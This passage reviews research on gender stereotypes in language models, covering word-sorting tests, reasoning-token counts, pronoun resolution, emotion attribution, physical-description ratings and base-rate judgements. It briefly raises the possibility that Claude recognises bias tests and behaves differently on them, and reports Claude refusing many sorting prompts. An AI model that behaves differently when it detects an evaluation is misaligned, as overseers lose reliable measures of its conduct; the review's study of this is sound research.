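Translation can also change the test. French, for instance, has separate masculine and feminine forms of "professional", so a translated list may contain a clue to gender that the English one lacks. Liang and Mahmoud acknowledge that machine translation may have shifted meanings. They also had no human scores to compare with the model's, so it is unclear whether the low French result reflects weaker stereotypes among French speakers, less French training text or the translation.

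*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) had seven models sort positive and negative words between "cisgender" and "transgender", and found a similar bias in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly.

Liang and Mahmoud tested GPT-4 with direct questions about gender, using the first 100 gender questions from BBQ. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype. When the text did not contain the answer, GPT-4 scored 0.22 in Arabic and 0.16 in both Chinese and French. These scores would have been close to 0 if the model had nearly always declined to pick a person, as it did in Bai's English test. GPT-4 may therefore be less even-handed in other languages, even when the question is direct.

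When the text did contain the answer, the scores were much higher, at 0.60 in Arabic, 0.53 in English and 0.51 in French. But this version of the score counts every answer that fits the stereotype, including correct ones. If the text says that the woman is the nurse, a correct answer raises the model's bias score. The full benchmark is designed to balance such cases, but the first 100 questions may not be, so even a model that answered all of them correctly could appear biased.

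## Reasoning models: effort on counter-stereotypical pairings and the effect of reasoning

The word-sorting test records only a model's final answer. Reasoning models also write intermediate text before they answer, and researchers can use its length as a rough counterpart to human response times on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Developers train these models by rewarding correct answers, and the models learn to break problems into steps as a result. To multiply 23 by 48, a reasoning model might write that 20 × 48 is 960 and 3 × 48 is 144, then answer 1,104. Researchers call the words and pieces of words in this text reasoning tokens.

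Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted the reasoning tokens that five models used for stereotype-consistent and stereotype-inconsistent pairings. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026. People sort stereotype-inconsistent pairings more slowly. By analogy, a model that uses more tokens to pair women with careers than with family would be working against a learned association. Lai (2026), in *When AI Hesitates*, assumes that more reasoning tokens mean more effort.

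Researchers measure a reasoning model's effort in tokens rather than time because time depends more on the hardware than on the problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* gives this reason in describing a study led by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, in which people and reasoning models worked on seven types of problem. The models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. Arithmetic took both the least effort, and puzzles with coloured grids took the most.

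### Sorting names by instruction

In Lee and Lai's gender-career test, each prompt starts with lists of eight male names, eight female names, eight career words and eight family words, followed by an instruction. In the consistent condition, the instruction is to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, and in the inconsistent condition it is the opposite. The prompt then gives one name, such as Steve, and the model must answer with one word, "career" or "family". The instruction determines the correct answer, whereas in the word-sorting test the model is free to choose.

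The researchers combined 16 names, two conditions and 20 wordings of the final request to make 640 prompts per model. Two more gender tests used words such as "brother" and "she" instead of names, and paired them with maths and arts or with science and arts. A model has no memory of earlier prompts, so practice with one pairing cannot interfere with the other the way it does in people.

The table gives the average number of tokens in the consistent condition, then in the inconsistent one, with Cohen's *d* in brackets. A positive *d* means the model used more tokens when the instruction went against the stereotype.

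| Model | Career/family | Maths/arts | Science/arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 70 → 99 (0.58) | 124 → 160 (0.53) | 92 → 154 (1.05) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 177 → 209 (0.49) | 186 → 214 (0.42) | 181 → 205 (0.28) |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 94 → 108 (0.43) | 88 → 102 (0.45) | 94 → 105 (0.37) |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 175 → 181 (0.20) | 169 → 188 (0.47) | 170 → 176 (0.20) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 280 → 213 (−0.64) | 260 → 193 (−0.74) | 230 → 183 (−0.56) |

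All 15 differences are statistically significant. In four of the models, the difference runs in the same direction as in people on every test, while in Claude it runs in the opposite direction on every test. In a short account, Lai writes that reasoning models work longer on information that defies stereotypes, just as people do, but does not mention that Claude is an exception.

The size of the difference varies a great deal. On the career test, o3-mini used 41 per cent more tokens in the inconsistent condition, while Qwen used only 3 per cent more. Cohen's *d* does not fully reflect this variation. Qwen's increase of 19 tokens on the maths test gives a *d* of 0.47, but DeepSeek's larger increase of 24 on the science test gives only 0.28 because DeepSeek's counts varied more.

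The token counts for o3-mini are also imprecise, since OpenAI's system reported them only in multiples of 64. Its average increase of 29 tokens on the career test would result if 45 of every 100 replies moved up by one 64-token step. Lee and Lai describe o3-mini's effect sizes as consistent with those from human IATs. The effects are in the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable because, as with word vectors, the variation is not between people.

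### Why Claude reversed the pattern

Lee and Lai suggest that Claude's safety training caused the reversal. Across all ten of their tests, which also covered race, age, illness and non-social topics such as flowers and insects, Claude refused 2,756 of 12,920 prompts, the most of any model. The term "IAT" appeared in its reasoning for 1,672 replies. A topic analysis assigned 88 per cent of Claude's reasoning to a topic with words such as "bias" and "stereotype", compared with less than 4 per cent for the three other models whose reasoning was accessible.

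Nearly all of the refusals and mentions of "IAT" came from the race tests, so they cannot explain the gender results. Claude refused nine prompts on the career test, four on the maths test and none on the science test. The researchers left refusals out of the main analysis, and including them changes the career result only from −0.64 to −0.66. "IAT" appeared in the reasoning for two of the 1,920 gender prompts.

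Discussion of bias is harder to rule out as the cause, because the 88 per cent figure is an average over all the tests. But Claude reasoned more about bias in the inconsistent condition, where its replies on the gender tests were shorter. Those replies should have been longer if discussing bias lengthened its reasoning. Lee and Lai accept that discussion of bias does not explain the token counts and call the cause an open question, although they still name safety mechanisms as the likely cause in their conclusion.

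Caution could still explain the reversal if the stereotype itself triggers the caution. An instruction to put all women under "family" states a stereotype, and Claude may reason for longer before following it. Three results fit this explanation. In the race tests, 84 per cent of Claude's refusals came in the consistent condition. Claude also showed the usual pattern on the two non-social tests, with a *d* of 0.24 for flowers and insects and 0.34 for musical instruments and weapons. Its token counts for gender varied about twice as much in the consistent condition, as they would if most replies were short and some included a long passage about stereotypes.

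The explanation fits less well with Claude's result on the test that paired young and old people with pleasant and unpleasant words. Claude showed the usual pattern there too, though age is at least about as sensitive a topic as gender and science. Lee and Lai have published the reasoning text, so a researcher could count how often Claude objects to the instruction in each condition of the gender tests. That would test the explanation much better than counting tokens.

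### Difficulty, caution or an odd instruction

For the other four models, the simplest interpretation is that the inconsistent pairing is harder. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they receive a question, and tend to reflect excessively when their later reasoning conflicts with it. If a model's first guess for "Steve" is "career" but the instruction requires "family", the conflict could lengthen its reasoning. This would be fairly similar to the interference that psychologists believe slows people down on the IAT.

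However, models do not always use more tokens on items that people find harder. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that token counts correlate with people's response times when the task is to choose between possible explanations, even after adjusting for prompt length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested 50 items based on made-up words. Items that took people longer also drew more tokens from OpenAI's o4-mini, but the study found no general correspondence across models. Sorting a name is arguably more like a quick judgement about a word than like a logic problem, so the second result may be more relevant.

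*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same problem and found that models used more tokens when they got it wrong, while people spent less time. Lee and Lai's analysis of the gender tests includes every reply except refusals, so a few long, mistaken replies could account for some of the extra tokens on counter-stereotypical pairings.

Caution affects token counts in some cases. In the race tests, o3-mini used between 246 and 330 tokens on average even in the consistent condition, compared with about 60 for flowers and insects or instruments and weapons. The sorting was no harder, so the sensitive topic probably caused the increase. On the gender tests, o3-mini's counts were much closer to those for flowers and insects, which suggests caution had less effect there.

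Caution may affect human scores too. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used implicit bias test*, reports on an analysis of 109,000 IAT sessions covering 39 topics, which concluded that scores depend more on people's effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations. If that is right, a person's slow response, like a model's long reply, could reflect either caution or a stereotypical association.

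A third possibility is that the model spends tokens checking a strange instruction. In the inconsistent condition of the human IAT, people press the same key for Ben as for the family words. In the same condition of Lee and Lai's task, the model has to write "family" as the answer for Steve, and it might reread the instruction to confirm this. Lee's blog post *Implicit Bias-like Patterns in Reasoning Models* compares the task to driving in a world where green means stop and red means go. Drivers there would hesitate both because of their habits and because they would doubt that they had understood the new rule.

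The non-social tests are compatible with both explanations. Every model except Claude had a *d* of at least 0.68 for flowers and insects and for instruments and weapons, generally well above its gender results. Insects are hard to associate with "pleasant", but an instruction to always do so is also odd. The topic analysis weakly favours checking. The most common of its four topics has "think", "sure", "check" and "mix" among its typical words, and another has "even", "though" and "usual", but Lee and Lai did not consider either topic interpretable.

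A version of the test with two neutral answers, such as "left" and "right", would help explain the difference in tokens, since a model would never have to call Steve "family". If the difference disappeared, the oddness of that instruction would be the likely cause. The token counts show that most of these models process the two instructions differently, in a direction that matches the human stereotype, but they don't show why.

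The study also measured the extra processing, not the quality of the decisions, so its counts are not evidence that anyone would be treated worse. Lee's post raises that possibility with the example of a recruitment tool that does more processing on applications from female engineers and judges them less favourably as a result.

### Counting mistakes instead of tokens

Mistakes are a more direct sign of interference than the length of the reasoning, as long as researchers do not count refusals as mistakes. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, separate mistakes from refusals. Each of their prompts gives a model one word and two pairings, such as "male + career" and "female + family". The model must answer A or B, and the right answer is the pairing that contains the word's category. This format is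 closer to the human test, in which two categories share a key.

Suppose a model sorts all 80 words correctly in the consistent condition, but in the inconsistent one it refuses to sort ten and sorts the other 70 correctly. If refusals count as mistakes, its accuracy falls from 100 to 87.5 per cent, which looks like evidence of a stereotype even though the model sorted no words incorrectly.

The first stage of the framework therefore estimates the probability of a valid answer, meaning a clear A or B. The second stage uses only the valid answers and estimates the interference:

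Δ*P* = probability of a correct answer in the consistent condition − probability of a correct answer in the inconsistent condition

Both stages account for some words being harder than others, so a few unusual words have less influence on the result. Cohen and Kincaid tested three models on gender-career and gender-science pairings, with 960 prompts. The brackets in the table give the range that, under their statistical model, has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value.

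| Model | Δ*P*, career | Δ*P*, science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

Claude was 8.6 percentage points less likely to sort a career or family pairing correctly when the pairing went against the stereotype, or about seven extra mistakes in 80 words. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the two conditions, the estimate dropped to about 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gemini showed a small effect for careers only, and GPT-5 showed no detectable effect.

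Refusals and badly formatted answers mattered little. GPT-5 gave a valid answer to 75 of the 80 words in every condition, and the other two models gave at least 79. Because GPT-5's rate didn't differ between conditions, refusals of counter-stereotypical pairings can't explain its lack of interference.

Cohen and Kincaid conclude that interference depends on the model, and suggest that differences in training may explain this. Whether a model reasons before answering could also explain it. They ran each model with its default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason first and Claude Sonnet 4, which showed the most interference, does not. They also used a single prompt format, and small changes in wording had large effects on the word-sorting test.

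The results for Claude Sonnet 4 do not contradict the reversal in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the version before it, because the Sonnet 4 study counted mistakes and the 3.7 Sonnet study counted tokens. A model could reason for longer about a stereotypical instruction and still make more mistakes with a counter-stereotypical one.

### Switching reasoning on

Apsel and Jones ran the word-sorting test on four model families with and without reasoning, 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes. Each cell in the table shows the score without reasoning, then the score with it. A score of 1 is fully stereotypical and 0 is neutral.

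| Model | Career | Science | Power | All 15 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 0.99 → 0.23 | 0.64 → 0.28 | 0.58 → 0.03 | 0.413 → 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.70 → −0.25 | 0.589 → 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.519 → 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.462 → 0.461 |

Reasoning removed almost all of Claude's career stereotype and reversed its power stereotype. Its power score of −0.25 means it assigned about 62 per cent of the power words against the stereotype, for example "dominant" to Karen and "timid" to Steve. The GPT scores also fell on all three gender topics, but a clear science stereotype remained. Gemini and Llama showed no significant changes on these topics.

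The four comparisons differ in how well they isolate the effect of reasoning. Of the two that show large reductions, Claude's isolates it better because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The GPT comparison uses two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so some of the drop may come from other differences between them.

Llama's result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Llama 3.3 has no reasoning mode, so the researchers added "let's think step by step" to the prompt. But in the same prompt they told the model not to include any additional text in its response, so it could not write out any steps. Gemini's result is stronger evidence. Reasoning lowered its score for age from 0.87 to 0.10 but hardly changed its gender stereotypes.

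Reasoning might reduce the scores because it weakens word associations in general, or because it lets the model apply what it learned about stereotypes in post-training. Apsel and Jones designed a second experiment to distinguish between these possibilities. They used words that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near positive or negative words. For instance, "cause" often occurs near words such as "damage", and "restore" near words such as "health". People rate such words as neutral when asked, but show positive or negative associations with them on implicit tests.

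The models had to label words such as "joy" and "greed" with one word from each group. Without reasoning, they tended to match good words with good and bad words with bad. Reasoning did not significantly change this in any of the four families. If anything, the scores for GPT and Claude rose slightly. This favours the second possibility, that reasoning brings in learned norms about social groups, because developers have no reason to train a model out of associating "cause" with unpleasant things.

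The evidence is limited because this experiment used only eight neutral words and one list of pleasant and unpleasant words. The researchers also did not examine the reasoning text, so they could not tell whether Claude reached a stereotypical answer and then corrected it, or avoided one from the start. Claude may also have recognised a well-known kind of bias test, in which case the low scores would be a poor guide to what it writes when the prompt does not resemble a test.

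Reasoning does not reliably reduce bias in other settings. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, gave ten models a word-association test connected with medical decisions and found that step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. Apsel and Jones also cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on explicit measures, where models are asked openly about a social group.

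## Direct judgements of traits, jobs and bodies, compared with human ratings

People and models can answer direct questions in the same words or on the same scale, so their answers should be easy to compare. But many researchers compare a model's answers with ratings that people gave for another purpose, which makes it harder to tell whether the model's stereotype is stronger than people's.

### Jobs and ambiguous pronouns

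In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), Kotek, Dockum and Sun gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Grammatically, "she" could be either person. Each of the 15 sentences paired a job that people rate as typically male with one they rate as typically female. The researchers also swapped the positions of the jobs and changed the pronoun, so a model that always chose the nurse, or always chose the first person mentioned, would show no link between pronoun and job.

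The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". The abstract gives this as three to six times. The models mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous in only 5 per cent of their answers. But when the sentence included names, as in "Mary, the doctor", they picked the right person at least 97 per cent of the time, even when the answer went against the stereotype.

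The models' explanations were often wrong. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" or "she" can't go home until the grading is done. One model matched "he" to the professor and "she" to the teaching assistant, and its explanation both times was that the pronoun refers to the closest noun.

Kotek and colleagues then compared the models' choices with people's ratings of the jobs and with US labour statistics. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of jobs in the same order and 0 when they do so for half the pairs. For "he", τ was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics, so about 84 and 75 per cent of pairs were in the same order. For "she", the values were 0.49 and 0.46, too close to tell apart with only 30 jobs. The conclusion that models' choices match public perception more closely than they match the workforce therefore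 depends mainly on the sentences with "he".

The paper also concludes that models amplify stereotypes about women's jobs. That is less certain, because the researchers did not test people on the same sentences. Many people might also have chosen the nurse for "she", since readers tend to slow down when a pronoun clashes with a job's stereotype. As in the word-sorting test, a forced choice can turn a slight leaning into the same answer every time.

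As in the four-country survey by Kazemi and colleagues, models' judgements about jobs in newer work resemble people's, but they are not always more stereotyped than people's. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) had people and models guess someone's gender from social circumstances, including occupation. Both associated manual workers and business leaders with men, and homemakers with women. The models' associations for the male groups were slightly weaker than people's. The human sample was small, and the researchers described it as a proof of concept. The annotators had similar education and judged 100 examples.

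Gender seems to matter less when a description contains more relevant information. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) had 14 models and a group of people rate how likeable employees seemed from written profiles. Swapping the names and pronouns did not significantly change people's ratings, and the average human and model ratings correlated at 0.98 both before and after the swap. Judging by the margins of error, that correlation appears to come from only six profiles. These ranged from clearly likeable to clearly unlikeable colleagues, which made a high correlation easy to reach.

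### Anger and sadness

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) tested whether models attribute different emotions to men and women in the same situation. They took 7,586 short descriptions of events from an international survey in which people recalled times they had felt each of seven emotions. They then asked GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion that person would feel in each event.

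In about 213,000 usable answers, the models attributed anger to men 13,173 times and to women 7,042 times. They attributed sadness to men 6,886 times and to women 10,635 times. The largest Llama 2 model had one of the widest gaps, attributing anger to men about five times as often as to women. Mistral's answers differed least by gender.

The models associated sadness with women and anger with men, which matches a stereotype that psychologists have documented in people. The study compared one model's answers with the emotions that survey respondents had reported, but did not measure how strongly people hold the stereotype. In the role of a woman, Llama 2 13B correctly labelled 98 per cent of the events that had made people sad, but only 46 per cent of its "sadness" labels were right. In the role of a man, it correctly labelled 93 per cent of the events that had made people angry, but only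 51 per cent of its "anger" labels were right. One woman had reported feeling angry after a serious argument with someone dear to her. For this event, the smallest Llama 2 model answered "anger" in the role of a man and "sadness" in the role of a woman.

These mistakes suggest that the labels follow the stereotype rather than people's experience of the events. The mistakes don't show how often men and women feel angry in daily life, because the survey asked all respondents about the same seven emotions, regardless of gender.

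Newer results depend on how researchers ask the question. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) also gave models a role, combining gender with nationality, and again found more anger for men and more sadness for women. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead had six models judge another person's emotions. They wrote male and female versions of 1,000 photograph captions and had the models choose from 26 emotions. None of the models, which included GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3, showed a significant gender difference in anger or sadness.

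The paper says that most models were biased on at least one emotion, but its results show this for only three of the six models. Four of the 155 comparisons showed significant differences, when chance alone would normally produce about eight. However, the statistical test treated the two versions of each caption as unrelated, which makes small differences harder to detect.

The role-playing instruction may explain much of the contrast with the 2024 study. One version told the model to stay true to the "characteristics and attributes" of the role, which is close to asking for a typical man or woman. But the studies also used different models and situations, so only testing the same models with both kinds of question could settle this.

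### Physical descriptions

Many specialists in accessibility and AI fairness advise image-captioning tools to describe visible features, such as "short hair", instead of guessing whether someone is a man or a woman. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested whether such descriptions are gender-neutral. They collected 316 physical attributes, such as "a chiseled jawline" and "an hourglass figure". Language models supplied 170, people who looked at pictures of faces supplied 50, and 96 came from six popular novels.

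The researchers then collected 14,706 ratings from 304 people in the United States. Participants rated how likely someone is to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has the attribute, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely likely). Because they judged what other people would say, the ratings measure knowledge of a stereotype more than agreement with it. Each person rated a given attribute for only one gender, which prevented direct comparisons.

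For 53 per cent of the attributes, people gave one gender significantly higher ratings than the others. Ratings for women and men had only a weak negative correlation (−0.16), so people may associate an attribute with women without considering it unlikely in men. The correlation was −0.61 for attributes that people had supplied, but +0.27 for those from novels.

#### How closely people agree

No model can match human averages perfectly, because the averages contain noise. Wan and colleagues therefore calculated two human baselines. For the first, they correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, which shows how well a typical individual agrees with the group. The second estimates the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach:

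ceiling = √[variance between attributes ÷ (variance between attributes + variance between raters ÷ number of raters)]

Suppose the true ratings of the attributes have a variance of 1, individual raters add noise with a variance of 3, and 16 people rate each attribute. The ceiling is then √(1 ÷ 1.1875), or about 0.92. A typical individual would correlate with the rest of the group at only about 0.46, because the noise in one person's ratings isn't reduced by averaging. A model with a correlation of 0.60 would therefore agree with the group better than most individuals do, but still be well below the ceiling.

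In the real data, both baselines were highest for ratings of women, lower for men and lowest for non-binary people. People seem to share a less definite idea of what a non-binary person looks like.

#### What the models answered

Sixteen models each answered the same question with a single number. Averaged over the three genders, their correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.173 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 0.669 for Claude Opus 4.6. As a group, closed models had only slightly higher correlations than open ones. GPT-4o, which is closed, and the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, which is open, both averaged about 0.65.

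The models gave more ratings between 3 and 5 than people did, and fewer of 6 or 7. The models may therefore rank attributes much as people do but understate how strongly people associate them with a gender.

For the nine models whose results Wan and colleagues list in full, correlations with human ratings were lower for men than for women, but lowest for non-binary people in all nine. Wan and colleagues report that models agree with people less well about men than about women or non-binary people. The comparison with non-binary people holds only relative to the human baselines, because the baseline for non-binary people is lower and the models come closer to it.

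These correlations also measure stereotypes only indirectly. Some attributes, such as brown eyes, are common in all three genders, so a model can raise its correlation for each gender just by recognising which descriptions are common. A more direct test would subtract the rating for men from the rating for women and compare that difference in people and models.

Some model replies included objections to the question, such as that non-binary people can have any eye shape. These objections were far more common in replies about non-binary people than in replies about women or men. Nearly all came from Gemini 3 Flash and post-trained open models, and base models rarely produced them. Some of these replies still included a rating of 1. Without the accompanying text, that rating looks like a judgement that the attribute is very unlikely.

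#### Closer ratings without a better ranking

The researchers compared base and post-trained versions of the same models on correlation and root mean square error (RMSE). RMSE measures how far a model's ratings are from people's, and is the square root of the average squared difference across attributes. The table shows the published results averaged over the three genders, with the base version first.

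| Model | RMSE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.87 → 1.90 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.42 → 1.79 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.22 → 1.46 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.40 → 1.00 | 0.65 → 0.62 |

The error fell in all four models, but the correlation clearly improved only in Mistral. This is possible because shifting every rating by the same amount can change the error but not the correlation. Suppose people rate three attributes 3, 4 and 5, and a base model rates them 6, 5 and 7. The RMSE is 2.16 and the correlation is 0.5. If post-training lowers every rating by 2, to 4, 3 and 5, the RMSE falls to 0.82. The correlation is still 0.5, because the model still puts the first two attributes in the wrong order.

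Something similar probably happened here. The average human ratings were close to the middle of the scale, at 4.50 for women, 4.29 for men and 3.98 for non-binary people. Llama's base model could only have had such a large error if many of its ratings were far from the middle. Post-training seems to have taught the models to use the scale more as people do, but not taught most of them more about which attributes people associate with each gender.

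Training on the human ratings themselves did improve the ranking. An OLMo 2 model trained this way reached a correlation of 0.76 on attributes it had not seen, so noise in the human data cannot fully explain the other models' lower scores.

### Base rates and the people who use them

Gender can also be statistical evidence. If most pilots are men, an unknown pilot is more likely to be a man. The share of men among pilots is called a base rate. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet use base rates and how the models judge a person who does. They compared the models with people who did the same tasks in a 2019 study by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji.

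In the first task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Respondents estimate the chance that the man is the doctor. They then learn that one of the two, for example the woman, recently performed surgery, and estimate again. They also estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Bayes' rule gives the second estimate that follows from their other answers:

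chance that the woman is the doctor = (*W* × *D*) ÷ (*W* × *D* + *M* × *N*)

*W* and *M* are the first estimates that the woman or the man is the doctor, and *D* and *N* are the shares of female doctors and female nurses who perform surgery. If *W* is 30 per cent, *M* is 70, *D* is 40 and *N* is 2, the probability that the woman is the doctor, given that she performed the surgery, is about 90 per cent. If the man had performed it, the same figures would give a probability of 98 per cent that he is the doctor. The 8-point difference comes from the base rate.

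The second estimates from both people and the models were close to what Bayes' rule implied. Before hearing about the surgery, Claude typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at 67 per cent, and GPT-4o typically put it at 73 per cent. In a second version with a pilot and a flight attendant, both models gave the man a higher chance of being the pilot than people did. In at least 99 per cent of their replies, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, while people tended to allow for a few.

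In the other task, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" says the man is more likely to be a doctor. Respondents rate how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement is from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Other versions are about a butcher, a firefighter and a construction worker. The table shows the average ratings when respondents did this task on its own.

| Job | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
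|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.28 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Butcher | 3.48 | 2.85 | 1.06 |
| Firefighter | 3.54 | 2.50 | 2.39 |
| Construction worker | 3.82 | 3.58 | 1.54 |

Claude was much harsher than people for every job. GPT-4o was closer to people, and its ratings for the doctor did not differ significantly from theirs in the main test. According to the paper, both models, unlike people, were as harsh about lower-status jobs as about higher-status ones. This fits Claude's ratings for the butcher, but GPT-4o was far more lenient about the construction worker than about the doctor, and so were people.

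In the main experiment, respondents first worked through the pilot problem and later judged Person X's statement about the doctor. People's median ratings were between 3 and 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justice in all 840 replies.

When GPT-4o judged Person X without solving a problem first, its median was also 2, while the human median was 1.75. Solving a similar problem first may have made people more lenient without having that effect on GPT-4o, although the two human samples consisted of different people. GPT-4o was therefore more extreme than people only in some conditions.

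Vitali and Banaji call it hypocrisy to use base rates while condemning Person X. This charge is less clear for the doctor. If no nurse ever performs surgery, as the models almost always answered in the first task, then a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are both certainly doctors. In that case, Person X is wrong and "equally likely" is the right answer.

The firefighter version is better evidence of inconsistency. Claude used the base rate in 61 per cent of its replies, yet its average rating of Person X was 2.39. Those 61 per cent could have averaged no more than 3.3, which is below neutral, even if all the other replies gave the lowest rating. A respondent who agrees with the statistic might still suspect that a person who says it aloud is prejudiced, but that suspicion would not explain a low rating for accuracy.

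Claude also acted on its ratings in an imaginary money game. It gave nothing to a person who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents to one who thought the man and the woman were equally likely to be. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents, respectively.

Both models are well behind current ones, so newer versions may respond differently.

### Direction and typicality

A rating scale shows how warm or competent respondents consider a group, but not whether those qualities come to mind when they think of it. Americans, for example, rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and similarly competent, but when describing them in their own words, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, call the position on the scale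 "direction". They call the share of a stereotype that concerns a given quality "representativeness", or in plainer terms, typicality.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 87 social groups, and used word lists to identify those about warmth and competence. The typicality of warmth is the share of a group's 50 characteristics that are about warmth, whether positive ("friendly") or negative ("unfriendly"). The direction is the number of positive warmth words minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of warmth words. Suppose the model lists 20 warmth words for women, 18 positive and two negative, and ten for men, nine positive and one negative. The typicality of warmth is 40 per cent for women and 20 per cent for men, but the direction is (18 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.8 for women and (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8 for men.

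In GPT-3.5's answers, direction explained only 5 per cent of the variation in typicality for warmth and 6 per cent for competence. Warmth was significantly more typical of women than of men (*d* = 1.40), while the difference in direction narrowly missed significance (*d* = 1.00, *p* = 0.056). The paper treats the directions for men and women as similar, but a *d* of 1.00 is a large difference. Nurses and doctors illustrate the distinction between direction and typicality better than women and men do.

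*A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) sorted the characteristics from three models into 14 topics, including morality, ability, health and appearance. The models resembled people most in how often each topic came up, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.96. The correlations were 0.56 to 0.60 for direction and 0.11 to 0.27 for how positive or negative the words were. These figures average over all 87 groups, so they do not measure gender stereotypes specifically, and correlations across so few topics are imprecise.

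The two chatbots in that comparison, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, used more positive words than people did, while the base version of Llama 3 was neutral on average. Safety training may have made the chatbots' descriptions more favourable without changing the topics they cover. If so, a chatbot could rate women and men as equally competent but mention competence far more often when describing men.

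## Who appears in the stories and scripts that models write

When a request for a film about a doctor doesn't specify the doctor's gender, the model usually chooses one. Kazemi and colleagues, a team based mainly at the World Bank, compared this kind of writing with models' direct answers about the same roles. The direct answers were close to those of local people, but in several languages the models wrote about far more men.

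### The same roles in answers and in scripts

The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 260 people in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Respondents chose between English and a local language, which was Hindi in India, Swahili in Kenya, and Hausa or Yoruba in Nigeria. The survey covered 12 occupations, such as engineer and hairdresser, and ten domestic activities, such as shopping for groceries. Respondents said who most often does each one in their country, and the researchers converted the answers to scores:

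| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Almost always men | −2 |
| Most often men | −1 |
| Both equally | 0 |
| Most often women | +1 |
| Almost always women | +2 |

The eight models were GPT-5.1, four general-purpose open models from Meta and Mistral, and three that developers had adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. Each model first answered the survey questions in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o mini placed the answers on the same scale.

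The models then wrote scripts and other media from prompts that did not mention gender, such as one for a short video about "an American person working as a medical doctor". GPT-4o mini scored each text −2 if its single protagonist was a man and +2 if its single protagonist was a woman. A text scored 0 if it had no single protagonist or did not reveal the protagonist's gender. Refusals to write a text also scored 0.

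Two human annotators checked 160 of these texts. Both identified a specific gender in only 71, and GPT-4o mini's coding matched theirs in 69 of those. The automatic coding is therefore reliable when a character's gender is clear, but it is often unclear.

### More men, but smaller differences between roles

When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that correlated with the survey at 0.81 on average. When models wrote stories and scripts, the correlation fell by about 0.23 on average across all eight models, and the average score moved 0.72 points towards men (plausible range 0.34 to 1.10).

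The table shows average scores across the eight models for some of the roles, ordered from most female to most male in the direct answers.

| Role | Direct answers | Written media | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for groceries | +1.57 | −0.01 | −1.58 |
| Playing with children | +1.31 | −0.52 | −1.83 |
| Cook | +1.16 | −0.94 | −2.10 |
| Farmer growing food for the household | +0.13 | −1.32 | −1.45 |
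| Medical doctor | −0.81 | −0.33 | +0.48 |
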